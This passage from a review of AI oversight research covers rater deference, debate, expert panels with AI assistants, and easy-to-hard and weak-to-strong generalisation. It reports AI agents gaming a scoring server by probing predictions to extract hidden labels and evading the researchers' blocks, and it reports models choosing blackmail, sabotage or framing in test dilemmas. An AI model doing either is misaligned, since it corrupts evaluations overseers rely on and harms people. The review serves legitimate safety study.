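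The second study gave people more time and access to other sources. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of model-generated questions to research, which is a simple form of decomposition. For a Lojban translation, for example, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of two similar words.

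The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. The suggestions may have been too weak to help, since experts thought only about 40% of them would guide a non-expert's research productively. Ten other people researched the questions without any AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study. But ten people are too few to establish that people do better without AI.

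On average, the freelancers' research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who finds that four of a model's five claims are true may become more confident in its conclusion, even if the conclusion depends on the fifth. Participants who could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer showed the same pattern.

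GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and neither method was a full debate with several rounds, so these results don't rule out better methods. But they show why beating ordinary consultancy is not enough. In the newer debate experiment, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, chose it 85.3% of the time before reading any debate. Someone who asked Sonnet and accepted its answer would have done much better than the human judges.

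A rater who always defers to a model is not overseeing it. The rater approves all of the model's mistakes, and training on those labels would reinforce them. Researchers should therefore report how often raters are right when the model is wrong, as well as their overall accuracy. A method could match open consultancy in overall accuracy and still be more valuable if it caught more of the model's errors.

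### Experts with an AI assistant

Experts can use an AI assistant too, but this makes it harder to find an independent reference to test them against. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities. They then saw the system's scores and reasons and could revise their own. They knew the system could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors in some of its scores.

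On the scores without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Their agreement with one another rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50.

The improvement in accuracy is partly circular, because one researcher set the reference scores after reading both the AI's comments and the experts' ratings. An expert who moved towards the AI could therefore also move towards the reference. When the researchers used only the experts' unaided scores as the reference, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. No group rescored the videos without AI help, so some of the gain could also come from scoring them a second time.

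The rise in agreement doesn't depend on the reference, but people who all see the same score may move towards it even if it is wrong. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people who had read the same AI critique of a paper gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers gave 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them see the same strengths and weaknesses, or it may have anchored them to the same opinion, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

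There is better evidence that Dong and colleagues' system sometimes detected things the experts had missed. The AI flagged a claim in one biology video that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, a stage of cell division. Cells actually copy it earlier, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. A biologist could verify the error without trusting either the AI or the panel.

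The experts also caught some of the AI's errors. They clearly disagreed with it in 44% of their judgements of planted errors, compared with 10% of their judgements of correct scores, but they rarely changed their own scores in either case. A company using such an assistant should therefore record whether experts disagree with it, because the final scores alone would not show some of the errors they noticed.

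### Parts that are still hard to judge

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are ready for the hardest judgements in AI safety research. They focus on estimating the probability that a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Like other fuzzy tasks, this has no clear criteria for success, and researchers can't safely check the answer by releasing the system and watching what it does.

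Their first objection is that splitting up such a task can leave parts that are still contested. For example, researchers may study deception by training a small model to deceive. A rater assessing the new system would have to decide how relevant that experiment is to it, and two experts could agree on every measurement but still disagree about this. Many oversight methods assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly. A mistake about relevance could invalidate the whole assessment.

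Discussion between experts, better interfaces and careful selection of judges could help. Bowkis and colleagues expect that these measures won't be enough, because people's judgement on these questions has basic limits.

Combining the parts is also difficult when they share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that undermines them all, the chance is at least 10%. A rater who assumes the errors are independent could judge each study's uncertainty correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

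Debate avoids this problem when a claim breaks down into a chain of logical steps, because one false step defeats the argument. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain pieces of evidence whose links may be hard to see. AI researchers that share training data and a reward model may also make the same mistakes. Reading fewer studies would simplify the calculation, but if an AI system chooses them, the rater has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from forecasting and safety engineering, where people already map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

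They still consider decomposition useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment research. When a task has many parts, it may not be enough for each part to be only slightly easier to judge. In the example of the report with ten claims, a rater who judged each claim correctly 90% of the time would accept a sound report only 35% of the time.

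## Training on labels people can check and relying on generalisation

When people can't judge some outputs even with help, a company can collect training labels only for outputs it trusts raters to judge. It then relies on generalisation, meaning that the model applies the same standard to new, harder work.

Researchers have tested two versions of this idea. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are right but cover only easy items. For example, a company might train a model to review research reports using only short reports with simple mistakes. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the labels cover hard items too, but they come from a weaker supervisor and some are wrong. Researchers hope a stronger model will learn what the supervisor was trying to reward without copying the errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains that, unlike scalable oversight,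 weak-to-strong methods are meant to make good use of supervision that remains unreliable.

### Correct labels on easy items

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the easy-to-hard version in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), with questions ranging from third-grade science to college level. They trained models on easy questions and compared their scores on hard questions with those of the same models trained on hard questions. Easy training usually gave 70 to 100% of the improvement that hard training did. For example, if training on college questions raised a model's score on such questions from 50% to 60%, training on easier ones would usually raise it to between 57% and 60%. The paper concludes that even a company that cares only about hard questions can do better by collecting easy labels, because hard labels cost more and contain more mistakes.

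This probably works because the models had already learned most of the science during pretraining. The training questions mainly show a model what kind of answer people want, and third-grade questions do that about as well as college ones. Easy examples should help less when the model lacks the knowledge, or when harder questions need to be judged by a different standard.

Sun, Yu and colleagues applied the idea to reward models in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They trained a reward model on step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems from the three easiest of five difficulty levels, then used its scores to select solutions to harder problems. A 34-billion-parameter model that wrote 1,024 solutions per problem reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test, although the test also included easy problems. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a step that divides by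 zero is wrong at every level, whereas an ambitious research plan can fail for reasons that never come up in a simple one.

Newer results are less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) ranked questions by how well many AI models had answered them, then trained models on one level of difficulty and tested them on others. Training on easier questions did not consistently help with harder ones, or vice versa.

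That challenges the earlier findings but doesn't overturn them, since Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and a question can be easy for a person but hard for a model. A company that relies on raters needs its model to generalise from items people find easy to judge to items they find hard, and neither paper measured exactly that.

Leaving out hard items can also make a model more accurate on unfamiliar data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) trained a model that reads both images and text. The model was notably less accurate on unfamiliar data when 13.5% of its training items were hard than when it trained only on easy and medium items. The hard items caused larger changes to the model at each step, so a small number of them could dominate the training. The test data was unfamiliar rather than harder, so the result doesn't establish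 that easy labels are enough for hard outputs.

### A strong model with a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the other set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small AI model in place of human supervisors and a larger one in place of a future model that people can't reliably judge. They trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new items, some of which it got wrong. They trained the large model on the small model's labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the large model on the correct labels and called its accuracy the ceiling.

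They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

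A student with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. In this example, even a student with a PGR of 1 would get one item in five wrong. PGR is also unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling model. If they score 78% and 80%, a one-percentage-point error in the student's measured accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

On 22 language tasks, a student based on GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to let the student keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with its supervisor, which raised the share recovered to nearly 80%.

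A strong student model can outperform its weaker supervisor partly because scattered mistakes in the labels tend to cancel out during training. The student may also already have the knowledge needed to answer correctly, so that even poor labels are enough to indicate which of its abilities to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this second explanation.

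The results were much worse for reward modelling, the task closest to learning from preference labels. When students learned to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, PGR was usually about 0.1 and rarely above 0.2. If the supervisor were 60% accurate and the ceiling were 70%, a PGR of 0.1 would mean the student was 61% accurate. Burns and colleagues suspected that a pretrained model's knowledge of what raters prefer is harder to draw out than its knowledge of, say, whether one sentence follows from another. Training the student on the comparisons without their labels first helped.

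### Nine AI agents and a preference dataset

Anthropic researchers have since got far more out of weak labels on preferences. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

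One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, resembles the Dawid-Skene algorithm in treating the weak model as a fallible rater. It first has the untrained strong model judge each pair of answers, using several prompts and both answer orders. It then estimates how often the weak model is wrong on different kinds of item and combines the two models' judgements.

Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, while the weak model picks B and is right about 60% of the time on similar items. The odds in favour of A are (70/30) × (40/60), or about 1.56, so A still has a 61% chance of being better and the method favours it despite the weak label. The strong model trains on these probabilities, and its new estimates replace the old ones in the next round.

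The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the version that scored best. Some also changed one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels for the items they were least sure of. Wen and colleagues had not expected these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

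Tests on new data give a better idea of the methods' value. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets, while another method worked on mathematics but not on code. Wen and colleagues then tried the method that resembles Dawid-Skene on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with chat preference data and Anthropic's own training system. Accuracy rose by only half a point, which could be noise. The model's initial predictions of which answer was better were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they made the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

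This fits the idea that weak labels mostly bring out what a model already knows. If so, the method may not help much with AI safety proposals, unless models scored poorly on TASTE mainly because they used a different standard than the experts did.

The chat labels that Wen and colleagues call ground truth are themselves a reference standard, since the training data came from people's ratings and preferences. A student with a PGR of 1 would have learned those preferences as well as a model trained on them directly, including any unjustified preference for long answers.

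### No answer key for the hard items

All three accuracies in the PGR formula require correct answers, and so did the hard test questions in the easy-to-hard experiments. When nobody can tell which outputs are better, a company can't calculate PGR or find out whether training on easy items worked. It also can't repeat the agents' search, which needed a score after every attempt. It would have to use a method that worked on another task and hope that it works on this one.

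Test labels with some random mistakes would still be useful. Suppose a tenth of the labels in a two-way choice are wrong at random. The 60%, 72% and 80% in the earlier example would appear as 58%, 67.6% and 74%, but PGR would still be 0.6 because both gaps shrink by the same proportion. Mistakes that the test labels share with the supervisor do more harm, because they make the supervisor look more accurate than it is and lower the student's score when it corrects them.

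Results on easy items can't replace the missing answers, because reward models that favour different things can fit the same easy labels. Suppose raters label only pairs in which one answer has an obvious error, such as calling Paris the capital of Germany. A reward model that favours true answers would match every label, and so would one that favours whatever an ordinary rater would believe. The two models would score the answer with the misattributed sugar limits differently, but the training and test data contain no such pair. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a general version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

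Burns and colleagues acknowledged two reasons why their results could be too optimistic. A future model might predict human mistakes far better than GPT-4 could predict those of a GPT-2-level model, which would make the human mistakes easier to copy. Today's models were also trained on many correct human answers to the kinds of question in the tests. For tasks beyond human ability, there may be no such answers, and so less knowledge for weak labels to bring out.

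### Two ways to validate a training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the work developers want done, from the training proxy, which is a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. A model that gets good at the proxy may have learned what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly, which would help with the true task. But if the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, the model may have learned only to predict their results.

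They propose two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could learn enough about how generalisation works to predict whether a skill will carry over to the true task without measuring it there. Or they could get better at evaluating the true task, perhaps through scalable oversight, and check the model's performance on it.

Predicting how a model will generalise from labels people can check to harder tasks would need a theory that holds on tasks where nobody can test it. Researchers don't yet agree even on how well training on ordinary exam questions transfers between levels of difficulty. Studying a model's internal workings might help, because two models that give the same answers on easy items could arrive at them differently.

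The second route requires evaluating the true task, and a company that can do that could also train on it directly. Bowkis and colleagues reply that training on a proxy might still be more efficient. If a reliable evaluation took a panel of experts a full day per item, the panel could not label 100,000 items for training, but it could check 100 of the model's judgements. If 80 were right, the company would know the model's accuracy to within about eight percentage points. That would be enough to reject a bad proxy, provided the panel's own judgements were sound.

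Bowkis and colleagues also suggest training models on different proxies and comparing them on recently solved research problems, as with tests of oversight methods. More such problems would be available for older models, because their training data ended earlier. The experiment with pairs of AI research ideas came close to this, but it covered only ideas that somebody could test.

Bowkis and colleagues are also unconvinced that training on ever more tasks with checkable answers will eventually make models good at tasks without them. Models write well even though good writing has no clear criteria. This is weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly, because people can usually recognise good writing, so developers could train for it directly.

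### Good conduct in new situations

Training a model on one kind of case can sometimes change its behaviour in very different cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which worked well enough for chatbots but not for models that could act on their own, for example by sending emails. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it behaved badly in the dilemmas.

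| Training examples | Amount of text | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, handled well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, although the model in them only talked to a user and never had to act. They also gave the best results on a separate, broader audit. Training on near-copies of the test reduced bad behaviour on the test but not on separate audits, so a company that looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

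The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite its responses to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues tried using the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training, which had learned from preference labels, to choose which of the similar dilemmas to train on. This did even worse than the set that left the rate at 15%. They believe the reward model was poor at judging good behaviour in this setting, so its standard may not have generalised from the cases it was trained on.

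Otherwise the study provides little evidence about judging hard outputs. Almost anyone can recognise blackmail, so the researchers could easily tell whether the training had worked. The model may also have already known that blackmail was wrong and only needed to act on that knowledge. A model comparing two research plans has to work out which is better, and good advice about ethics may not help it do that.

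A related Anthropic project also had the advantage of objective tests that could show whether its methods worked. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduced failures such as deception and sycophancy in small models. The best method held up in a separate audit and on a model 4.5 times larger.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' failure with near-copies of the test is an example, but their success with advice shows that training can carry over. Lindsey's remark concerns conduct more than judgement. But if a trait as general as good character can fail to carry over between situations that people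 can check, a company has little reason to assume that a reward model's standards will carry over to outputs that people can't check.
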